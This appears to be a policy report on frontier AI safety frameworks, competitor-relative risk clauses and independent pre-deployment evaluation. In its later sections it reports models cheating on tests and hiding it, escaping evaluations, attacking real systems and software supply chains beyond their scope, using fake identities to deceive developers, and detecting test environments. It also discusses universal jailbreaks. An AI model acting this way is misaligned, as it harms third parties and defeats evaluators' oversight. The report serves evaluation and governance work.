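| OpenAI's clause on adjusting safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | A rival's release has changed the risk, and weaker requirements would not add meaningfully to it | The requirements stay |
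| Anthropic's promises to delay | Anthropic | It has a clear lead, or all its close rivals have contained the risk | No promise to delay applies |
| Anthropic's marginal risk analysis | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes its board and trust | How its models and protections compare with competitors', and how this affected the decision | Anthropic needs another justification to go ahead |
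| The EU Code's exemption from external evaluation | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | The model is no riskier than a suitable reference model | Independent evaluators test the model |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to weaken its own rules. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. None of the four conditions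 requires an outsider to confirm that the other developer's model is dangerous or poorly protected.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The last condition could require very little in practice, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. If the rival had released an open-weight model, the limit on overall risk would have to provide most of the protection, and OpenAI would again be judging that risk against a baseline that already included the rival's model.

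The clause may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with promises that partly depend on what competitors do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

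Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives the company's reason for taking competitors into account: if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened. It promises to delay its own work in two situations. If it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", meaning one as capable as its own, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

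Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when competitive pressure would be strongest. Anthropic can still pause in that case, and writes that it would strongly consider it. Both promises also cover only models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, so a model dangerous only in biology would trigger neither. For biological weapons, Anthropic separately plans to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now, regardless of what rivals do.

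OpenAI must keep its requirements in place until it confirms something about a rival, whereas Anthropic is free to continue until it establishes something about its rivals that makes a promise to delay apply. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Companies can learn little about each other's closed models, so what each policy allows under uncertainty may matter more than the rest of its wording.

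Anthropic has stricter rules for what it calls a marginal risk analysis, an argument that its own systems' risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with relevant competitors, with some redactions allowed. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect its public mission, must both give their approval. These requirements leave a record that outsiders can criticise, but everyone who approves the argument still belongs to the company or its own institutions.

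Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter normally requires qualified independent evaluators to test such a model in addition to the developer. A developer may skip independent testing for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It has to show that it foresees no materially different route to harm, that the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and that no other known difference would raise the risk.

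This rule differs from the others in its choice of reference model. The reference model must have been found to have acceptable risks under the Code's full assessment, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know the model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A rival's reckless new release would not qualify, even if anyone could download it. Since few companies know enough about a competitor's closed model, most will probably compare a new model with one of their own.

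Company clauses can also have legal effects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law can enforce less when more of a company's commitments depend on what its rivals do, because a developer that lowered its safeguards under a clause like OpenAI's could argue that it had followed its framework.

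### The rising baseline

A rule that compares each model with the latest one on the market can permit a large increase in danger through a series of small steps. Suppose a test of dangerous capability gives today's best model 100 points. Over the next year, companies release five models, each scoring 10% more than the last, and each company calls its release a small step. If s is the size of a step and C₀ the starting score, the score after n releases is:

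Cₙ = C₀ × (1 + s)ⁿ

The five models score 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161. Each company was right that its model was only 10% ahead of the previous one, but the fifth model scores 61% more than the original. At this rate, the eighth would score more than double the original. A regulator that allowed any step of up to 10% would never have had a reason to act.

Tests may also fail to detect the individual steps. Suppose the original model succeeds in 20% of attempts at an attack, and each release raises the rate by a tenth. The first release then succeeds 22% of the time and the fifth about 32%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for laboratory trials, telling 20% from 22% would take about 6,500 attempts per model, while telling 20% from 32% would take about 200. Evaluators who compared each release only with the one before it could therefore report no significant difference five times in a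 row, even though a much smaller test of the fifth release against the original would probably have revealed the change.

The five releases need not come from the same company. If three competitors take turns releasing models, each can cite another's model as evidence that its own adds little. Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 companies' safety frameworks in 2025 and found that several measured risk relative to competitors. They warned that this could let standards weaken collectively over time.

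A single release can have the same effect at once. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model scoring 161 while the others still sell models scoring about 110. Every model scoring 161 or lower would then have no marginal capability on this test, and a regulator following the rule strictly would have no reason to require safeguards on any of them. The least careful developer would have set the standard for the rest. If open-weight models kept trailing the frontier by the four to seven months UK AISI estimated in July 2026, closed models' dangerous capabilities would regularly become part of the baseline.

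Some relaxation may still be justified, since safeguards on a closed model do less good once an equally capable open-weight model exists. But an open-weight model that matches the closed one on a test may be harder to run, less reliable or weaker at other tasks. Requirements for closed models should therefore be relaxed only as far as the evidence shows the models are equivalent.

### Restricting one model among several

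The opposite policy, ignoring what else is on the market, also has drawbacks. Suppose three public models can find the same flaw and the government withdraws one. Attackers can still use the other two, while companies that relied on the withdrawn model for security work lose time. Anthropic similarly argues that if many widely available models can already find a flaw, it is better for Fable 5 to help the software's owner find and repair it. Anthropic adds that the security community and the US government have long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws usually helps defenders more than attackers.

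This is a good argument against withdrawing a single product, but if the other two models are really equivalent, defenders can switch to them too, so the withdrawal does little harm as well as little good. To show that defenders lose more than attackers, a company has to explain why defenders would find it harder to switch. Plausibly, a bank may need months to approve a new supplier, and a hospital may refuse to send its code to a foreign company, whereas a criminal can open an account elsewhere the same day.

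Some attackers may not switch to an alternative, because they lack the skill to use it or find that it fails too often. If nine in ten switched and the rest gave up, the withdrawal would still prevent a tenth of the attacks. The government would have to weigh those prevented attacks against the repairs that defenders did not make, and it would need to know how well the alternatives performed the actual task.

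The argument also assumes that the other models will stay available. A company has to assume this because it can't control its competitors, which is why Anthropic calls the risks from other systems unavoidable. A government often can control those competitors. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time without AI and 5% of the time with model A, model B or both. Each model adds nothing while the other is on sale, so a government that judged them separately would restrict neither, even though the models had raised the success rate from 1% to 5%. If both are closed models, the government could require safeguards on both. So when a company shows that a rival's model can do the same dangerous thing, a regulator has as much reason to examine the rival as to leave the company alone.

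If B's weights are public, restricting A will not bring the rate back down to 1%, and the regulator may do better to help defenders repair their systems. It could also act before the next set of weights is released.

### Fixed thresholds and dated baselines

A fixed threshold stops the drift, because each model has to meet the same standard no matter how close it is to the previous one. In the invented example, a threshold of 130 points would catch the third release, which scored 133.

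With a dated baseline, the regulator still asks what a model adds, but compares the model with the tools available at a chosen time. OpenAI's High threshold in biology covers help to novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", so a competitor's release in 2026 cannot change the comparison. For CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a team would otherwise need a world-leading specialist, and a footnote gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

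OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, so the kind of help GPT-4 gave is part of Anthropic's baseline but not OpenAI's. Even if the companies' thresholds were otherwise identical, they could reach different conclusions about the same model.

No one can recreate the conditions of 2021 either. Search engines now give answers written by AI, and researchers have since published many more protocols and software flaws. A trial can only approximate the old baseline, as Gupta and colleagues did when they gave their control group a search engine but no AI model. This approximation will get worse as more ordinary tools include AI.

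An old baseline also becomes less useful for distinguishing between models. By late 2026, many public models probably offer more help than the tools of 2021 did. A rule that counts them all as dangerous may correctly reflect the overall change since then, but it can't show a regulator which model, if any, it would help to withdraw. A regulator can use an old baseline to support common safeguards for a whole group of models, but also needs a current comparison to decide whether to remove one of them.

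Thresholds also depend on the people who wrote them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity because of what the model could do, under a definition that doesn't mention rivals. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that contained the definition. It said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI described the changes as a tightening, and they may well be, but a threshold does not bind a company very firmly if the company can rewrite it just as its model crosses it.

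A published numerical limit would at least let outsiders see if a company weakened it. Partly for this reason, Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers state the maximum risk they will accept as a probability and a severity of harm. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining such a limit, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

Shared thresholds would remove part of the reason for rival clauses, since a careful company would no longer fall behind by waiting. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, as RBC-Ukraine reports in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Some of the proposed limits would rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grew, but a competitor's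 release alone would not raise them. Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a case for safety and whether the case was good enough. Neither company can impose such a system on other developers, and a developer outside it could still raise the baseline for everyone by publishing open weights.

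## How independent pre-deployment evaluation works

Several of these rules work only if somebody knows how one company's model compares with another's, preferably before either is released. A developer can rarely make this comparison because competitors do not share their unreleased models with it, but an outside body that has agreements with several developers can. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both test models before release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation.

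### From agreement to publication

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute explained how it runs evaluations. Its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, published in December 2026, illustrate some of the steps.

An evaluation begins with an agreement, since the institute depends on developers for access to unreleased models. The institute wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, because a company that could read the questions might train its next model on them. To protect developers' secrets, the institute gives each main company and each pre-deployment test a code name, and shares information only with named staff who need it.

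The institute concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best available. It has used the computing power spent on training as a rough guide, but admits that this can miss other risky systems. A small model built specifically for virology, for example, might never qualify.

Companies often keep training a model until shortly before launch, so the institute has considered doing most of its work on a proxy, an earlier version that resembles the final one. How closely the proxy must resemble the final model is an open question. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

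The institute asks for the model the company intends to release and a helpful-only version, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch the external safeguards on and off, to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) and to talk to the company's own testers. The testers' advice can keep an outside evaluator from underestimating the model. But if one company gives good advice and another gives little, the evaluator could wrongly conclude that the first company's model is more capable.

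Staff do much of the work before the model arrives. They write down the tasks, the scoring method, the human or model baselines and the rules for elicitation. They also draft the report, including the kinds of headline statement they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers can comment while the plans can still be changed. The institute calls this preregistration. If it published these plans with the results, outsiders could check that nobody had changed the scoring after seeing how the model did.

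Testing then proceeds in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they reveal a worrying increase in capability, staff spend another one to two weeks on tailored elicitation, new attacks on the safeguards and some work by human experts. A large increase can justify several weeks of full expert testing, sometimes including an uplift study. This approach saves time, but a model whose abilities appear only after careful elicitation could show nothing worrying in the automated tests and get no further testing. The institute considers the reliability of the lower tiers an unsolved scientific question.

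Developers do not always allow enough time even for the second tier. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short windows limit biological testing most. Active Site's laboratory trial gave each novice up to 39 sessions, which no evaluator could fit into a month, so biological tests before a release rely mainly on questions, computer tasks and expert conversations.

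Evaluators also have to check how a model got its score. UK AISI counts it as cheating if a model takes an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach a task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI found that models did not reliably disclose cheating when asked and that their written reasoning often gave no sign of it. Evaluators therefore have to monitor the model's actions, which takes time they may not have before a launch.

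The institute aims to report its findings to the developer before release so that the developer can strengthen its safeguards. The developer may also need to check the text for trade secrets or dangerous details. Readers should know whether it could only ask for such material to be removed or could also object to the conclusions. The developer may also present the findings itself. Gooding observed that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra described troubling independent results that the launch announcement left out.

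Evaluation results can reach the public well after a model's launch. UK AISI published its report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI began selling the model, so customers could not consider the findings at launch. TRT Haber reports that the Prime Minister had seen them before making a statement about AI on 30 November. OpenAI said it had released the model with tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and required extra vetting for wider access. It is unclear whether the institute's findings influenced either measure.

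### What each level of access can show

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model, information from the developer and time for testing. The table lists a question that each level would help answer when comparing two models.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Comparative question |
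|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, checkpoints, written reasoning, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | The system prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, a description of the safeguards | At least 20 | Which model does better on the same tasks, with and without safeguards? |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, the probabilities of possible outputs and the classifiers' responses | Also detailed evaluation methods and product settings | At least 20 | Which model could an attacker improve more by retraining, and whose safeguards are weaker? |
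| AL3 | Also the model's internal activity and full access to its classifiers | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 | Does either model have an ability that its answers do not reveal? |

AL1 is enough for most of the cross-model comparisons described so far, including capture-the-flag scores and success rates on cyber ranges. Its main weakness is that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. If they find a good prompt for one model but not for another, the scores will differ for reasons unrelated to capability.

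One advantage of AL2 is that evaluators can measure some success rates more precisely. Suppose a model would correctly answer a multiple-choice virology question 60% of the time. An evaluator who can only ask the question 100 times will estimate this rate with a standard error of about five percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049), but one who can see the model's probabilities can read the 60% directly. Seeing the probabilities helps much less on a cyber range, where success depends on thousands of successive choices.

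Fine-tuning can also reveal differences between models that look equally safe. AISI reported on its *Blog* in October 2026 that filtering dangerous data out of the training of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning. An evaluator who could only ask the models questions would have seen that filtering worked, but not that fine-tuning might undo it. For closed models, comparing them after fine-tuning is relevant if the developer sells fine-tuning or someone could steal the weights.

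At AL3, researchers can examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have worked best on open models, and that no outside evaluator had yet piloted them on a closed one. Anyone can apply them to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. An evaluator might therefore find a hidden ability in Kimi K3 only because it could examine that model more closely than GPT-6 Astra. A fair comparison should include results obtained with the same access to both models, even if the evaluator also reports what it found with deeper access to one.

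Real evaluations do not match a single access level. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers and details of known weaknesses, which goes beyond basic access. But outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the 20 working days in AL1, which is also an appropriate period for most evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had allowed more than 20 days. They consider AL2 achievable today, because companies can grant access through controlled interfaces without handing over the weights.

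Companies have some reason to hesitate to give evaluators more access. Output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, and a leaked record of weaknesses in the safeguards would help attackers. Evaluators who work with several developers may also unintentionally pass technical knowledge between them. Giving evaluators more time has a drawback too, because the company may change the model while the tests are still running.

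### The American arrangements

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had renegotiated those to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements allow tests before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies may take part in the testing.

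By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. This shows that it has experience, but the announcement does not list the evaluations or how long each took. A few hours of automated questions and a month of expert testing could each count as one evaluation. CAISI has published detailed assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but its tests of Fable 5's safeguards are known mainly from Anthropic's summary.

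The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second channel. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified cyber tests. The NSA's director uses these tests to decide which models are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Developers and the government would choose those partners together.

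The American order sets a maximum of 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days. The full period would just meet the minimum of 20 working days in the EU's Code, but a shorter one might not. Because the period comes before the release to partners, the government could also have longer before the public gets the model, depending on how long the partner stage lasts.

The designation depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was ordinary at hacking but exceptionally good at biology would not be a covered frontier model, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train on the tasks, but it may also prevent a company from checking why the NSA rated its model above a rival's. The order allows the government to share assessments with developers "as appropriate" and does not require it to publish them.

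The order also states that its testing provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence. But the Commerce Department used separate export-control powers against Anthropic ten days after the order, so a developer that volunteers for testing may still consider what the government could do if it refused.

Accounts differ on how much the administration weakened the executive order. The lobbying firm BGR, in its briefing *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls it a scaled-back version of a draft that President Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. But Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described the postponed draft as nearly identical to the final order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, said the same of a draft leaked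 on 22 May. The accounts may be based on different drafts.

On 30 June, the day the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic made four commitments. It would give the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and make staff available to help. It would report significant jailbreaks quickly and share the repaired safeguards for testing. It would supply joint research teams and significant computing power. It would also work towards a voluntary, industry-wide evaluation standard.

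Testing the repaired safeguards is useful because a repair can block the reported technique while close variants still work. The post does not specify how many days of access or how much computing power the government will get, or who decides whether a model advances capabilities "materially". If Anthropic decides and underestimates a model, it could release that model to the public without the extra testing.

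### Running rivals' models on the same tasks

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outside assessors who check a developer's own tests from those who apply their own methods and those who supply expertise the developer lacks. An assessor could confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic had each followed their own procedures and still be unable to say which company's model was more capable. To compare the models, the assessor must apply its own method to both.

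An evaluator with access to both companies' unreleased models can compare them in a way neither developer can. It can write private tasks, turn off both sets of safeguards, give each model the same budget and look for the best harness for each. It could also repeat the tests with safeguards on to see how much of the difference reaches ordinary users. UK AISI and CAISI came close to this in July 2026 with their joint test of Kimi K3.

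Suppose company A's next model succeeds in 60 of 100 simulated attacks and company B's in 30. A government that knew this could ask A for stronger safeguards before either launch. But telling A its rival's score would reveal B's commercial secrets. The evaluator could give A only its own score, show the comparison to a few officials, and publish both results once both models were on sale. UK AISI uses code names and separate access lists to protect companies from leaks, but someone must have access to both sets of results for the institute to compare them.

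Companies also launch models at different times. UK AISI periodically tests publicly available models to get baselines for comparing a new model with an older rival. If it later improves its harness or adds tasks, it has to retest the older model, which requires continued access to the same version. Private evaluators have the same problem. Irregular avoided it by testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on one fixed snapshot of its benchmark.

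Common tests can also show how well safeguards resist attack. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government press release from December 2025, reported that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied between companies.

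Hours of expert effort are a useful measure of a safeguard's strength while experts search for jailbreaks by hand. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once attackers can automate the search, the cost of computing and the developer's ability to notice repeated attempts may matter more. An evaluator ranking two companies' safeguards would then have to report all three.

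The field has few outside evaluators and no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum, so results from different evaluators are hard to compare. On 12 October, UK AISI published its view of which technical practices AI companies most urgently need and how it would help develop them. Shared practices would make results easier to compare, but for now the cleanest comparison comes from one evaluator testing both models.

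### Tests that reached real targets

Testing a powerful model without safeguards is itself dangerous. In July 2026, UK AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models, according to its incident report. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and turned off their cyber classifiers. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 harmful actions on the real internet. CyberScoop reported that they tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to contact people. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute disclosed the incident a week later.

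Two of the 19 actions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The number of runs in which each model overstepped would be a better basis for comparing how likely they are to overstep, because several actions in one run may follow from a single bad decision.

The test prompt named the simulated networks that the models could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. UK AISI said this may have contributed to the outcome. Willison was surprised that the institute had not restricted the models' network traffic. He was not at all surprised by the outcome, since the institute had also disabled the classifiers. His criticism is fair, but there was also a reasonable case for internet access. Attackers can look up documentation and download software, so a model without internet access may appear weaker than it is.

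A second testing firm disclosed similar accidents on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organisations because somebody had mistakenly left an outside testing environment connected to the internet. Developers' own tests have therefore caused harm too, which weakens any argument that such accidents justify giving outsiders less access.

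UK AISI has since changed its methods. On 1 October it described new security measures for its evaluations and the work still to be done, and on 23 October it published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the open-source project. Mathur noted that UK AISI ran all the Zero Energy tests reported in December without internet access. This made the tests safer for outsiders, but it also kept the models from using online tools or documentation, which is one more reason to treat their results as a minimum estimate of what they can do.

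The misconfigured router in Zero Energy was also a setup error, though its effects stayed inside the simulation. Evaluators are building increasingly complicated tests under time pressure. It would help if they published their mistakes, as UK AISI did in both cases, so that readers can judge which results were affected.

### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

The July accident also prompted UK AISI to build simulations in which a model could overstep its instructions in similar ways without reaching a live system. It tested GPT-6 Astra in them before the public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a complete supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that the real target relies on. The share was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and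 GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. The attacked software was outside the scope of the security test the models had been asked to perform.

Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The 29.2% figure is therefore not the rate at which Astra ignores an explicit prohibition.

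Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Asking is better than attacking without asking, but it offers little protection if the model accepts such a vague answer.

Help Net Security does not give the number of runs. If each model had the same number, the smallest that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The 95% Wilson intervals would then be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. For GPT-5.5, no attacks in 48 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, so the result would not show that it behaved better than Sol.

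The rate of completed attacks combines two things:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so it would complete more attacks even if both attempted them equally often. UK AISI reported that Astra also engaged in a range of unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate, which suggests that skill does not explain the whole difference between the models. Separate figures for attempts would show how much of the difference comes from a greater tendency to act without authorization.

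OpenAI's conclusion appears to be the opposite. OpenAI wrote in its system card that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* makes a similar claim about browsing and office work. Both sets of findings can be correct, because Astra may behave better in ordinary work but worse in a security test where attacking somebody else's software would help it succeed.

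OpenAI's tests are more useful to a company choosing a coding assistant, and UK AISI's to a company that wants a model to test its defences. UK AISI's independent result is especially useful because it concerns a danger OpenAI had itself identified. When OpenAI explained Astra's Critical rating, it said its safeguards had to cover two routes to severe cyber harm: unauthorised action by the model and misuse by attackers.

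UK AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result. A model that recognizes it is in a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or less freely because somebody may be watching. It is hard to conceal a test from a model. In April 2026, the institute placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment, and despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of testing limits its evaluations too.

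The institute thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them, so the measured rate does not describe how the public product behaves. The comparison also covers only OpenAI's models. Mythos 5 had committed most of the harmful actions in July, so running it through the same simulations would show whether the problem is limited to OpenAI's models or common among the most capable models.

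### Who evaluators depend on

Evaluators need access, money and permission to publish, and the companies or governments that provide these can use them to pressure evaluators. OpenAI gave UK AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, despite reports that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from the institute. But an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access to its next model may hesitate to publish a harsh finding. Applying the same rules to every developer would reduce this problem, since no company could gain by refusing access.

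Computing costs for a test can be modest. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $429, so 12 such runs would cost about $5,000. Running them one after another would take about three weeks, so an evaluator with little time has to run many at once. Building a range like Zero Energy also takes months, and CAISI, with its much smaller budget, would struggle to build many.

Anthropic's offer of computing power for government tests would ease the shortage. But if CAISI used the donated capacity mainly for Anthropic's models, it might draw out more of their abilities than it does with rivals' models, making Anthropic's look more dangerous by comparison. Anthropic could also withdraw its support after an unwelcome result. CAISI could avoid both problems by pooling contributions from all the companies and deciding for itself how to use them.

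Government evaluators are independent of the companies but not of their own governments. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed and lifted the June export controls, and its agreements follow directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the personal blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Lutnick told Axios on 1 September that "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked". Two days later, a senior Pentagon official said that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk. Neither remark was about test results. CAISI's staff may still do careful work, but outsiders have little protection against political influence if the methods and findings stay secret.

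Anthropic and OpenAI have also said they will embed outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator could inspect checkpoints throughout a model's training and read internal test results, instead of receiving one version shortly before launch. This could solve the problem of short test windows and make it easier to notice if the released model differs from the one tested.

Evaluators who work inside a company may come to share its assumptions, and the company may control which meetings they attend or which documents they see. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance was useful, but much weaker than seeing the results. An embedded evaluator should be able to read the underlying reports and publish its disagreements.

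If Anthropic and OpenAI each had a different embedded evaluator, comparing their models would require the evaluators to use the same tasks and budgets. Both companies would also have to let the evaluators share results with each other or with a common body such as UK AISI or CAISI.

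## Whether a regulator should wait for independent results

A government that learns that a model already on sale may be dangerous can leave it on sale while independent evaluators test it, or restrict it first and have it tested afterwards. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's warning. Several prominent critics accepted that a government should be able to restrict a model, but objected to how the government made this decision.

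### Testing first

On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected mainly to the standard of evidence, arguing that every company's safeguards fail against some narrow jailbreak, so a government that withdrew a model for each one would soon halt new releases across the industry.

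Senator Mark Warner, who does not share Anthropic's commercial interest, took a similar view. He told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be warranted, but called for clear rules, consistent standards and a law on testing and approving models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office published in August, senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive" as these capabilities emerge. They also criticised the process behind the June order and its lack of transparency.

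But no such law existed in June. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model. It recommends starting with executive measures, then passing a law that would also bind later administrations. Until then, asking the government to wait for a proper process means leaving the model on sale. A law that required testing first would also need to provide for emergencies, or a model would stay on sale during an emergency until testing was finished.

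### Acting first

Officials said they had tried a milder measure before the order. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that one official told Axios the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release. Another told POLITICO that export controls were "a last resort", according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks said in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* that the administration wanted the company to fix the fault and the model to return as soon as possible. Anthropic's side denies that officials offered it that choice.

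The best argument for acting first is that a government can reverse a withdrawal within weeks, whereas nobody can take back stolen data or undo the harm to patients when an attack shuts down a hospital. A withdrawal can also give the government time to prepare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. An agency that repairs its software in that time is safer whatever a later test finds. But this reason for withdrawal applies to any model that can find the same flaws, and it sets no clear end date because new flaws keep appearing.

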